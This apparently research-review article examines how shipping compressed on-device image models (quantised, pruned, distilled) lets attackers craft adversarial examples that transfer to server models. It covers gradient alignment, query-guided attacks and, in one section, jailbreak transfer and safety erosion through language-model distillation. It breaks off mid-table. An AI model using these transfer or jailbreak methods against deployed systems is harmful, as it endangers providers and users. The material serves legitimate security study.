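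Most of this research aims to stop competitors from stealing a product. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for on-device models. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft, and none addressed adversarial attacks. NNSplitter, for example, locks 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware, which reduces a stolen copy's accuracy to 10%, but the remaining weights may still help someone attack the server.

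Even a perfect secure environment has to return the model's outputs to the phone's owner. It can hide the exact gradients, so that an attacker has to train a surrogate on those outputs, as Huckelberry and colleagues did. The surrogate will be less faithful than a converted copy, but the provider can't see the queries used to build it.

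## Why attacks on the small model carry over to the large one

An attacker who has extracted the on-device model can compute its gradients, but not the server-side model's. The attack still works if the input changes that raise the small model's loss also raise the large model's loss. To a first approximation, that depends on the angle between the two models' gradients.

### A one-step attack on three pixel values

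Let $f$ be the server-side model and $g$ the on-device model, with losses $L_f$ and $L_g$ on an image $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the server's loss follows a nearly straight line:

$$L_f(x+\delta) \approx L_f(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla L_f(x).$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An attacker who runs FGSM on the on-device model uses $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_g(x))$, so the server's loss changes by about

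$$\Delta L_f \approx \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L_g(x)\big)\cdot \nabla L_f(x).$$

The attack uses only the signs of the on-device model's gradient. Changing a pixel value raises the server model's loss if the two models' gradients have the same sign for that value, and lowers it if the signs differ. Changes to the pixel values to which the server model is most sensitive affect its loss the most.

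Suppose an image has three pixel values and the server's gradient is (3, −1, 2). An attacker who had the server's weights could raise the server's loss by (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε. The table shows how much the attacker could raise it by using each of three on-device models instead.

| On-device model | Its gradient | Signs | Change in the server's loss | Cosine with the server's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
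| Quantised copy | (2.9, −1.1, 2.1) | +, −, + | (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε | 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | (1, 2, −0.5) | +, +, − | (3 − 1 − 2)ε = 0 | 0 |
| Reversed gradient | (−3, 1, −2) | −, +, − | (−3 − 1 − 2)ε = −6ε | −1 |

Every number from the quantised copy is slightly off, but the signs are all correct, so the attacker loses nothing by using it. The unrelated model has the correct sign for only the first value, and the losses from the other two cancel the gain.

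Adding a step along the reversed gradient lowers the server's loss, which makes the image harder to misclassify. But an attacker who subtracts the step raises the loss by the full 6ε, and a query or two will show which direction works. A model with exactly opposite gradients therefore exposes the server as much as a copy does, and of the three models, the one whose gradient is at right angles to the server's exposes it least.

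### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the general case. If the rule caps the straight-line distance between the two images instead of the change to each pixel value, the best step follows the surrogate's gradient itself, scaled to length ε. Dividing the loss this adds on the target by the loss a white-box attack would add leaves

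$$R = \frac{\nabla L_g \cdot \nabla L_f}{\|\nabla L_g\|_2\,\|\nabla L_f\|_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is the input-gradient similarity, and in the linear picture it is the share of the white-box gain that the attacker keeps.

The share is slightly different under the per-pixel cap, because FGSM uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient and ignores the sizes. A surrogate with the gradient (0.1, −5, 0.1) has a cosine of only 0.29 with the server in the example above, but it still delivers the full 6ε because all its signs are right. Such cases matter less in images with thousands of pixel values. If the entries of the two gradients follow a joint normal distribution, the share under the per-pixel cap equals the cosine on average.

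Even a cosine of 0.3 can be dangerous, because an attacker with a cap of 8/255 then gains about as much as a white-box attacker with a cap of 2.4/255. Undefended classifiers often fail at that level. *TRS* (2021), a study of how attacks transfer between models that decide together as an ensemble, tested a standard AdaBoost ensemble on CIFAR-10. Under a 50-step white-box PGD attack with a cap of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the ensemble classified 2.1% of images correctly.

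Demontis and colleagues checked the formula on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. They trained targets and surrogates on separate data, using several kinds of classifier. Transfer attacks came closer to white-box attacks when the two models' gradients were better aligned, and the correlation was statistically significant. But the models were small. The neural networks in the digit test had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

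The provider has both models, so it can measure this cosine before a release without running any attacks. An outsider can't compute it, because that requires the server model's gradient.

Alignment was one of three factors in their analysis. Another was the size of the target's gradient, which determines how much damage an attack can do regardless of the surrogate. The relative fooling rate largely divides out this effect. Gradient size may help explain why attacks often transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A, even though the cosine is the same both ways. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) found that gradient size and cosine together predicted transfer reliably, and that a simple training penalty could make transfer equally strong in both directions.

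The last factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if someone trained it again on a different sample of data. An attack on a model whose loss varies a lot tends to exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better on average from surrogates trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. They compared simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of classifier, though, and rounding or pruning a finished network doesn't necessarily make its loss less variable. Their result therefore doesn't show that phone models make good surrogates because they are small.

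### From two gradients to a bound

*TRS* turned the role of alignment into a theorem. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, the probability of transfer is at least roughly

$$C - k\sqrt{1-S},$$

where $S$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input, and $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers that depend on the models separately. The guaranteed rate of transfer rises with $S$. A matching upper bound, which applies when the permitted change is small, also rises with the cosine.

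Both bounds depend on smoothness, which is how slowly a model's gradient changes with its input. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes its gradient by at most $\beta d$, and a linear model has $\beta = 0$. The smoother the two models, the closer the bounds and the more informative the cosine. If the models are not smooth, gradients at right angles guarantee very little, because two decision boundaries can lie very close together while crossing at right angles nearly everywhere.

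These bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how often attacks transfer, because they depend on the worst case over all inputs, which nobody can measure for a real image classifier. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) used the same kind of bound to study adversarially trained surrogates. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but can make its gradients less aligned with the target's, so a little of it may help an attacker more than a lot.

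In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss took an approach that doesn't use gradients. They proved that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers. "Sufficiently small" means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources. The universal attack therefore needs far more computing power than its victims have, whereas a phone owner attacking a large company's server has less. The theorem is little help in judging whether one particular phone model exposes one particular server.

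### What compression does to the gradient

Gradients from different models overlap even when the models share no weights. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) divides a surrogate's gradient into a part that transfers across models and a part specific to that surrogate, which lies mostly in fine pixel-to-pixel detail. As a simplification, suppose two separately trained models have identical shared parts, and their specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine similarity between their gradients is then 0.5 if the shared and specific parts are the same length, and 0.2 if the specific part is twice as long. A compressed copy of the server model can do better than any outsider's surrogate because it also inherits some of the server model's specific part.

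Rounding the server model's weights to 8 bits changes them very little. Costa and Pinto (2024) pointed out in *David and Goliath* that converting the phone's file to get gradients in effect turns the quantised network back into a full-precision one. This makes it harder to attack the phone's model but is ideal for attacking the server's, because the restored weights differ from the server's by at most half a rounding step.

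Costa and Pinto nevertheless found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision networks and their 8-bit versions. They attributed this to misaligned gradients and "quantization-shift", in which rounding inside the target either removes a small change or enlarges it to a whole step. But they were attacking the quantised model with examples made on the full-precision one. A full-precision server doesn't round this way, so quantisation shift can't protect it. They also used tiny networks designed for microcontrollers.

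*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) is harder to reconcile with the simple account, because it tested attacks in the direction that matters here, from the compressed model to the full one. Single perturbations designed to make a model misclassify many different images had limited success when they were generated on quantised models and used against a full-precision one. The study also found that quantisation masked gradients, and an attack that starts from poor gradients would probably transfer badly even between models with nearly identical weights.

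By contrast, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) studied networks trained with weights as small as one bit and found that attacks transferred very poorly between them and full-precision models. The paper too pointed to misaligned gradients. However, these networks were trained with the rounding in place rather than rounded from a finished model, so separate training may explain much of the difference.

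**Pruning** the smallest weights removes the ones that usually contribute least to the input gradient. In a linear model, the weights are that gradient. If they follow a bell curve centered on zero, setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero gives a gradient whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.96. Errors can build up over the layers of a deep network, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that examples made on a ResNet50 fooled pruned networks from other families about as well as they fooled the unpruned versions.

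The choice of which weights to prune affects how well attacks transfer. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (2022) used gradients on adversarial inputs to make this choice, which removed many more large weights than an ordinary gradient-based method did. The pruned network correctly classified far more of the adversarial examples made on the original network than the original did, but attacks made directly on the pruned network still worked.

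Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, but doesn't directly train it to match the teacher's gradients. If the two models' outputs agreed at every point around an image, their gradients there would agree too. But training images lie far apart, and the student's outputs can change differently from the teacher's between them. Distillation therefore tends to make the gradients only loosely similar, and if the student has an unrelated architecture, its gradients may be no closer to the teacher's than those of a model trained from scratch.

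**Retraining** starts with the server's weights and changes them. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of their CIFAR-10 ResNet50 for 200 passes through the training data and used copies saved along the way to attack the original. This ordinary fine-tuning lowered the RFR of one-step FGSM from 0.82 to 0.54, but the RFR of the stronger ten-step PGD stayed at about 1.0 throughout. The average number of queries in a query attack rose from 20 to 70.

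They found a similar pattern when they varied the architecture, using smaller networks cut from a once-for-all network. As the sum of the differences in depth, width and filter size grew, the RFR fell from 1.00 to 0.65 for FGSM but only from 1.00 to 0.95 for PGD. They acknowledged that this sum is a crude measure of how different two designs are.

### Where the linear picture fails

The formula predicts that a surrogate with a lower cosine should always do less damage, yet PGD succeeds steadily. One reason is that raising the loss further makes no difference once the server misclassifies the image. Suppose the server misclassifies the three-value image once its loss has risen by 2ε. The server's own gradient raises the loss by 6ε, but a surrogate that delivers a third of that gain also fools the server. White-box PGD often raises the loss more than it needs to against undefended models, so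 an attacker can lose a good deal of alignment before the RFR drops.

Curvature also makes the straight-line estimate less reliable. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured how far a model's gradient turns when random noise moves each pixel value by up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual cap. For an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average cosine between the gradients before and after the noise was 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. It was 0.36 for Swin-B, a newer image network, and 0.98 or more for three adversarially trained models. For many ordinary networks, the straight-line estimate therefore becomes inaccurate well inside the cap, and a single cosine measured at the original image describes only the beginning of the attack.

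A ten-step attack depends on alignment throughout its steps. Jiang and Chen ran attacks with and without randomly resizing the image at every step, a common trick, and looked for what distinguished the images on which resizing changed the result. The change in alignment at the original image didn't help identify them for any of the eight pairs of models tested. The change averaged over the ten steps was associated with the result for all eight pairs, but the typical correlation was 0.22, which explains only about 5% of the variation between images, so alignment is less useful for predicting which images will fool the large model than for ranking surrogates.

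*TRS* shows that models' gradients can be at right angles where an attack begins and still offer no protection a few steps later. One of its CIFAR-10 ensembles was trained to keep its members' gradients at right angles on the training images, with no requirement to be smooth. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under one-step FGSM with a cap of 0.02, but none under 50-step PGD with half that cap. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, so they don't measure transfer from one model to another.

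Hidden gradients can make a model look safer than it is. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so comparing the raw gradient of a quantised network with the server's may give a meaningless result. Bernhard and colleagues found severe gradient masking in networks that round their intermediate values, and concluded that quantisation offered no robust protection. To learn how similar the two models are, a provider should measure the gradient an attacker would use, computed with the rounding steps replaced by slopes.

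### Measuring similarity

Hong and colleagues compared three ways to measure how similar an on-device model is to the server's. Each takes a vector from both models for the same image, computes the cosine and averages over 1,000 images:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x} \cos\big(v_f(x),\, v_g(x)\big).$$

The vector $v$ is one of the following:

- **Outputs:** the raw scores for each class, before the model turns them into probabilities.
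- **Input gradients:** the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
- **Last-layer activations:** the values just before the final classification layer, which serve as the model's summary of the image.

They tested these measures on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 and the seven on-device models they had made for it. Input gradients predicted vulnerability best. The most similar model was the best source of transfer attacks, and the least similar was the worst. Query attacks also succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, as similarity rose.

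Outputs are a weaker guide to whether an attack will carry over, because two accurate models tend to give similar scores to the same ordinary photograph. An attacker needs to know how those scores change when the image changes, and two models can give an image the same score but respond differently to the same change.

Comparing activations has two more basic problems. The first is that the cosine requires two vectors of the same length, but MobileNetV2 summarises an image in 1,024 numbers and the ResNets use fewer. The second is that the order of the numbers is arbitrary, even between models of the same design. Suppose one network summarises a cat as (5, 0, 1, 0) and another, trained separately, as (0, 5, 0, 1). They may have learned the same two features and stored them in different places, with final layers that read them accordingly, but the cosine is still 0. Hong and colleagues said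 this happens easily when models train separately from scratch. Input gradients avoid both problems when the models take images of the same size, because the gradients then have the same length and each position refers to the same pixel in both models.

Attacks became much less successful once input-gradient similarity fell below about 0.3 to 0.4. In that range, the RFR was 0.1 to 0.25 for FGSM and 0.3 to 0.8 for PGD. Query attacks succeeded on 55% to 90% of images and took 1,000 to 1,600 queries on average. A similarity of 0.3 is still far above chance, which helps explain why PGD remained so effective. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

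Seven models are too few to establish a threshold, especially when they fall into two groups. The quantised and pruned models had FGSM RFRs of at least 0.90, and the others had RFRs of 0.21 or below. With no models in between, the data can't show whether the danger falls sharply at 0.4 or gradually between the groups. The 0.4 threshold may also not apply to other datasets. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between an ordinary ResNet50's gradients before and after a tiny random change to the image is only 0.64, whereas Jiang and Chen measured 0.85 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

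## How much each compression method exposes the original

In December 2022, Hong and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred from each kind of on-device model. Their server-side models were two ResNet50s, one for CIFAR-10 (91.0% accuracy) and one for ImageNet (75.3%). They used FGSM and PGD on each on-device model to turn 1,000 random test images into adversarial examples, within the usual cap, then tested these on the server model. They ran everything five times, and the table gives the average RFR, where 1.00 means as much damage as a white-box attack.

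| On-device model | How it was made | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8-bit quantisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | pruning | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18 | distillation | 0.18 | 0.70 | – | – |
| NASNet | distillation | 0.09 | 0.40 | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | training from scratch | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
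| NASNet | training from scratch | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| SqueezeNet | training from scratch | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| *Attacker's own ResNet50* | *training from scratch* | *0.17* | *0.66* | *0.34* | *0.74* |

The last row gives the baseline for judging a release. Under PGD, releasing the quantised model raised the RFR from 0.66 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 1.00 on ImageNet.

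The ImageNet figures, which make pruning look much safer than it does on CIFAR-10, are probably an artefact. The reported RFR averages 0.44 under FGSM and 0.77 under PGD, but when Hong and colleagues pruned an ImageNet ResNet50 again, as the starting point for testing their defence, its RFR was 0.97 and 1.00. The 0.44 average also has a very wide spread, ±0.29, even though the pruned model's accuracy was exactly 73.0% in every run. We would expect this if they had used one pruned network to attack five separately trained servers, only one of which was its parent. One run at 0.97 and four at 0.34, the level for an unrelated ResNet50, would average 0.47 with a spread of 0.28. The same calculation for PGD gives 0.79, close to the reported 0.77. If this explanation is right, a pruned model exposes its own parent almost completely on both benchmarks.

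Sub-networks cut from a once-for-all network were nearly as revealing. The server ran the largest network in the set published by Cai and colleagues, which reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and the phone ran one of six smaller networks cut from it. PGD examples made on the sub-networks had RFRs between 0.95 and 1.00, with 0.95 for the smallest, which had half the layers, half the width and the smallest filters. Examples made on a separately trained MobileNetV2 reached only 0.53, although it was slightly more accurate than the smallest sub-network (72.0% against 70.6%). The gap probably overstates the harm a little, because an attacker who trained a network of the server's own design might have done better than the MobileNetV2. Only one published network was available to test, so these figures have no measure of spread.

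### Does distillation expose the teacher?

The distilled ResNet18 had an RFR of 0.70, which is within the baseline's run-to-run variation (0.66 ± 0.11). Hong and colleagues nonetheless concluded that distillation often makes the server model easier to fool. They suggested that training a student to copy the teacher's outputs makes the two models more alike.

Testing that would require a ResNet18 trained from scratch, and they didn't report one. Without it, we can't tell whether the 0.70 comes from the teacher's outputs or from the ResNet18's design, which belongs to the same family as the server's. They did train NASNet both ways, and the distilled version was a worse surrogate (0.40 against 0.46). It was also less accurate (81.8% against 84.7%), so the distillation may not have worked well. MobileNetV2, which wasn't distilled from the server model, reached 0.72. This evidence suggests that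 an on-device model's architecture matters more than whether it was distilled.

The compact networks show the same pattern. On ImageNet, all three had RFRs of 0.35 or less, compared with 0.74 for the attacker's own ResNet50. An attacker who could train a ResNet50 on similar data would have no use for them, but one without such data might, because the provider trained them on the server's training set.

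Poor accuracy could explain why SqueezeNet was a weak surrogate on ImageNet, where it classified only half the images correctly. But accuracy can't explain much on CIFAR-10, where SqueezeNet reached 89.1%, within three percentage points of MobileNetV2, and still had an RFR of only 0.45.

### What the provider pays for a safer model

Hong and colleagues described these results as a trade-off between security and effort. A provider can quantise a finished model, prune it or cut out a sub-network without further training, but these methods expose the server model most. Training a new network takes much more effort and exposes the server model less.

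The main drawback of compact networks is the training they require, though they sometimes lose accuracy too. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 was as accurate as the server's ResNet50, while the pruned model lost about three points. A provider who chose pruning there would have shipped a model that was less accurate than MobileNetV2 and revealed more about the server model. On ImageNet, the compact networks did lose accuracy, though NASNet lost only about four points.

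One way to try to save computation is to start from the server's weights and keep training until the copy differs from the original. As described earlier, this lowered the RFR of FGSM but left that of PGD at about 1.0, even after 200 passes through the data. Judging by other figures in Hong and colleagues' paper, the server model's own training also lasted about 200 passes. With the same computation, the provider could therefore have trained a new ResNet50 from a random start and lowered the RFR of PGD to 0.66. The starting weights seem to matter much more than the length of training afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes for accuracy, which the copy already has, so it doesn't train the copy to respond to changes in the image differently from the original.

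Changing the architecture while keeping the weights had the same limited effect. Among the once-for-all sub-networks, halving the number of layers in each block gave an FGSM RFR of 0.94, and shrinking only the filters gave 0.87, but no combination of reductions helped much against PGD. An attacker who holds the on-device model can run ten steps of PGD as easily as the single step of FGSM, so a provider that tested only with FGSM would badly overestimate the protection.

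### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tested two cloud services that train models for customers and prepare versions for devices. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the device model computed the same function as the server model, apart from quantisation and different software libraries. Transfer attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and query attacks needed fewer than 20 queries. A customer could expose the server model in this way by accepting the default settings.

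Google's AutoML gave a much less dramatic result. The service trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for the cloud and another for devices, and the cloud model returned only a label. The device model came as a TFLite file, so Hong and colleagues had to get their gradients from an approximate copy. FGSM examples made on it scored 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for examples made on six other models. Under PGD it scored 0.10, no better than the others. (An RFR requires white-box examples made on the target, which nobody outside Google could produce, so these scores are probably plain losses of accuracy.)

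They blamed the weak results on the cloud service, which accepts only whole-number pixel values, so rounding can erase small changes. Rounding can't be the full explanation, because at a cap of 8/255, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly eight, a whole number. The approximate gradients may have been poor, or the service may have built its two models quite differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the AutoML test with REOM, the later tool for converting TFLite files.

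### Earlier tests of pruning and quantisation

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) described much the same threat three years before Hong and colleagues did. In one example, an antivirus company ships a compressed malware detector. A malware author could study the small model, learn to evade the full one, and then use the same method against the company's other products.

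The researchers tested two small networks, one for handwritten digits with 431,000 weights and one for CIFAR-10 with 1.3 million. After pruning or quantising each network, they retrained it for 300 to 350 passes over the training data, which gave the compressed copies plenty of time to drift from the original. They deliberately chose attacks that transfer poorly between networks. One of these, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. When they trained the same network twice from different random starts, only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred from one copy to the other on digits, and 60% on CIFAR-10.

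Attacks made on moderately pruned copies still fooled the original. They stopped working only when the copy had lost nearly all its weights, and by then it had lost so much accuracy that a company would be unlikely to ship it. Quantisation hardly changed how well attacks transferred to the original when the network kept more than 8 bits per value, but they transferred less well at 4 bits.

Zhao and colleagues attributed the change at 4 bits to their number format, which had only one bit for the whole-number part and so capped large values. If one weight in the original is much larger than the rest, the best attack changes the pixels connected to it. In the 4-bit copy, several weights may be capped at the same value, so an attacker studying the copy can't tell which matters most to the original. Many small weights also become zero, as they do in heavy pruning. Zhao and colleagues called the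 resulting protection marginal.

These results agree with Hong and colleagues' finding that attacks still transfer after long retraining when the copy starts from the original's weights. The attacks may have been unusually strong, though. Going by the paper's wording, one of them could change each pixel value by 0.02 per step, with no cap on the total. Over twelve steps that could add up to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than seven times the usual cap of 8/255, and larger changes generally transfer better.

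The main contrary evidence is *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, which reported limited transfer of attacks between pruned and full models. It studied universal perturbations, single patterns that make a model misclassify many different images. All the models were versions of ResNet18, tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with perturbation size capped at 10/255.

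The limited transfer came from soft filter pruning, one of its two pruning methods, which removes filters while the network is still training and lets them grow back between rounds. Patterns made on that network did only about half as much harm to the full model as patterns made on the full model itself. The other method started from the finished network, removed the 30% of activations that responded least in one block, and fine-tuned what was left. Patterns made on these copies did as much harm as patterns made on the full model. So here too, a copy made from the finished server model fully exposed it, and a network that had developed differently from early in training was safer. The soft-pruned network was also much less accurate on CIFAR-10, reaching 79.5% against the full model's 94.0%, though on SVHN it lost less than half a percentage point.

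The timing of the rounding also helps explain the study's quantisation result, which seemed to conflict with the idea that rounding barely changes a model's gradients. The study's quantised networks were trained with rounding in place and used only 2 to 4 bits for most weights and intermediate values, whereas Hong and colleagues rounded a finished model to 8 bits. The low-bit networks' gradients were also misleading on CIFAR-10. Patterns made on a quantised network fooled that network on 54% to 63% of images, while patterns made on the full-precision and pruned models fooled it on at least 67%. An attacker with the target's own weights should do better than one using another model, so the patterns made on quantised networks were poor attacks to begin with.

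An attacker with a better way of computing gradients through the rounding might have succeeded more often, so it would be unwise for a provider to rely on that failure for protection. However, other tests have also found that attacks transfer less often after quantisation-aware retraining.

Much of the remaining research, including *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tests transfer in the opposite direction, from the full model to the compressed one. These tests are appropriate when a public model is compressed and attackers may have the original, but they are weaker evidence about the risk to a private server model. The TinyML experiments with microcontrollers are also inconclusive about that risk.

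### Patches that survive extreme quantisation

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can cover part of the image with an adversarial patch, a small, brightly coloured square designed to make the model misclassify the image. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) made patches on full-precision classifiers and tested them on versions with fewer bits. They also tested patches on networks with different designs. Some of their CIFAR-10 results appear below as the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

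| Patch made on | Target | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | 84.2 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 75.2 |
| ResNet-20 | VGG-19 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 70.2 |

The patches in the first row measured 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image. Patches of 12 by 12 pixels succeeded 95.6% of the time at 32 bits and 84.9% at 2 bits. Moving or rotating a patch made little difference.

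On ImageNet, 50% to 66% of the patches fooled 2-bit ResNets, down from 96% or more at full precision. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a second kind of patch, first developed at Google, dropped from 95.7% to 48.9% against the VGG-16 network. Guesmi and colleagues therefore overstated the results when they summarised them as success rates above 70% even at 2 bits.

Quantisation gave much more protection against small changes spread over the whole image than against patches. In tests with FGSM, PGD and two other such attacks, the 2-bit and 4-bit models resisted slight changes better than the full-precision model did, but their accuracy fell steeply as the changes grew. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) described an earlier study by Lin and others, which also found that quantised models were more robust to small perturbations but less robust to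 large ones. Rounding can absorb a slight change in an intermediate value. A patch changes those values much more, and Guesmi and colleagues still saw strong responses to it inside the 2-bit networks.

Input-gradient similarity doesn't explain why patches transfer. For patch attacks, the cosine between the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit models was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.10 at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues called these values relatively high because pixel-level attacks had lower cosines, with 0.08 at 2 bits. All of these values are below the 0.3 to 0.4 range where Hong and colleagues saw attacks become much less effective, yet the patches still worked most of the time. The models were also trained with quantisation, which may be why even the 8-bit gradients differed so much from the 32-bit ones.

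The second row of the table matters most to a provider deciding whether to ship a model. A patch made on ResNet-20, an unrelated network of the same general family, fooled the full-precision ResNet-56 on 84.2% of attempts, compared with 86.4% for a patch made on ResNet-56 itself. At 4 and 2 bits, the ResNet-20 patch did slightly better than the ResNet-56 one. If patches are good enough for the attacker's purpose, withholding the on-device model does little to protect the server, because the attacker can use almost any surrogate instead.

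### Distillation in language models

Distillation may matter more for language models, which companies often shrink by training a small model on a large one's answers. The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, published in 2026, examined 33 kinds of jailbreak across 20 models with public weights. Jailbreaks transferred better when they worked strongly on the first model and when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts.

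That was only a correlation, so the researchers made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. In each of three pairs, they asked the teacher only harmless questions and trained the student on the answers for one pass. To keep the student's safeguards in place, they also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals.

The student's internal similarity to the teacher rose early in training and then levelled off. The largest gain came from training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of a larger Gemma model from a different company. Their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, while the study's models rarely scored above 0.5. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12.

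After distillation, jailbreaks that worked on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. This held for all three pairs, for a standard set of published jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the student, and at every jailbreak strength the researchers tested. The student had learned something about the teacher's weaknesses from answers unrelated to them. Distillation had no such clear effect in Hong and colleagues' image experiments, but those lacked the before-and-after comparison that makes this result convincing.

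Three pairs and one pass of training are a small basis for estimating the effect in a commercial product. The researchers also found that distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one barely changed their similarity. They suggested that models in the same family are already about as similar as distillation can make them, since developers often train the small versions on the same data or on the large version's outputs. A company's small model may therefore be a good surrogate for its large one even without further distillation.

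The same experiment weakens the case that shipping a small model creates the danger. If an outsider can improve a surrogate by asking the server ordinary questions, they can do it whether or not the company ships a model. These queries look like normal use, so they are unlikely to alert the provider. Shipping a distilled model mainly saves the attacker this work and expense, and gives them a student that may have learned from far more answers than they could afford to collect.

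Students can also pick up unsafe behaviour directly. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened the safety training of two language models by varying amounts and distilled each into a student, using text with nothing overtly harmful in it. The students inherited part of the weakness. For Qwen2.5, the transfer ratio reached 0.61 and grew steadily as the teacher's safety training was weakened further. For Llama-2, it was 0.25 to 0.32, and transfer appeared only after the weakening passed a threshold. This is another case in which harmless-looking answers passed on more than the teacher's useful skills, though the study did not test adversarial transfer.

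Some attacks don't transfer even when they work perfectly on the first model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change its internal representations. The internal attacks succeeded against the image classifiers and language models they targeted, but did not transfer to other models. They did transfer between models that handle both images and text when the models' internal representations aligned closely enough. A quantised copy would probably align that closely with the original server model, but an attacker would gain little from this, because an outsider can send inputs to the server but can't change its internal representations.

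## Using the on-device model to guide queries to the server

An attacker whose transferred example fails can still learn from the server's answers, and the on-device model can show which queries are worth making.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the server returns a probability for each class. The attacker can compute the server's loss $L_f(x)$ from the probability of the correct class, then move the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ in some direction $u$ and query again. Dividing the change in loss by $\sigma$ gives the slope of the loss in that direction. Repeating this for $q$ random directions, each of length 1, gives an estimate of the gradient:

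$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L_f(x+\sigma u_i)-L_f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i.$$

The attacker then runs PGD with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient. This is the random gradient-free method, or RGF.

Estimating the gradient from queries alone takes many queries because images have so many pixel values. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) implies that the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $q/(D+q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of queries and $D$ is the number of pixel values. With 50 queries, the cosine is about 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. For one step of the attack, raising the cosine to 0.3 would take about 300 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. A surrogate with an input-gradient similarity of 0.3 gives the attacker an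 equally accurate gradient estimate without any queries.

### Tilting the probes towards the surrogate

Cheng and colleagues' attack, prior-guided RGF (P-RGF), tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be that gradient scaled to length 1, and let $r_i$ be a random direction at right angles to it. Each probe then goes in the direction

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i.$$

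The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the probes have no component along the surrogate's direction. At 1, they would all be identical, so the attacker skips them and uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged.

The best weight depends on $\alpha$, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the server's. Cheng and colleagues proved that it is 0 when $\alpha^2 \le 1/(D+2q-2)$ and 1 when $\alpha^2 \ge (2q-1)/(D+2q-2)$. Between those limits it is

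$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2Dq-\alpha^4D(D+2q-2)-1}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and 50 probes per step, the formula gives these weights:

| Alignment $\alpha$ | Best weight $\lambda^*$ |
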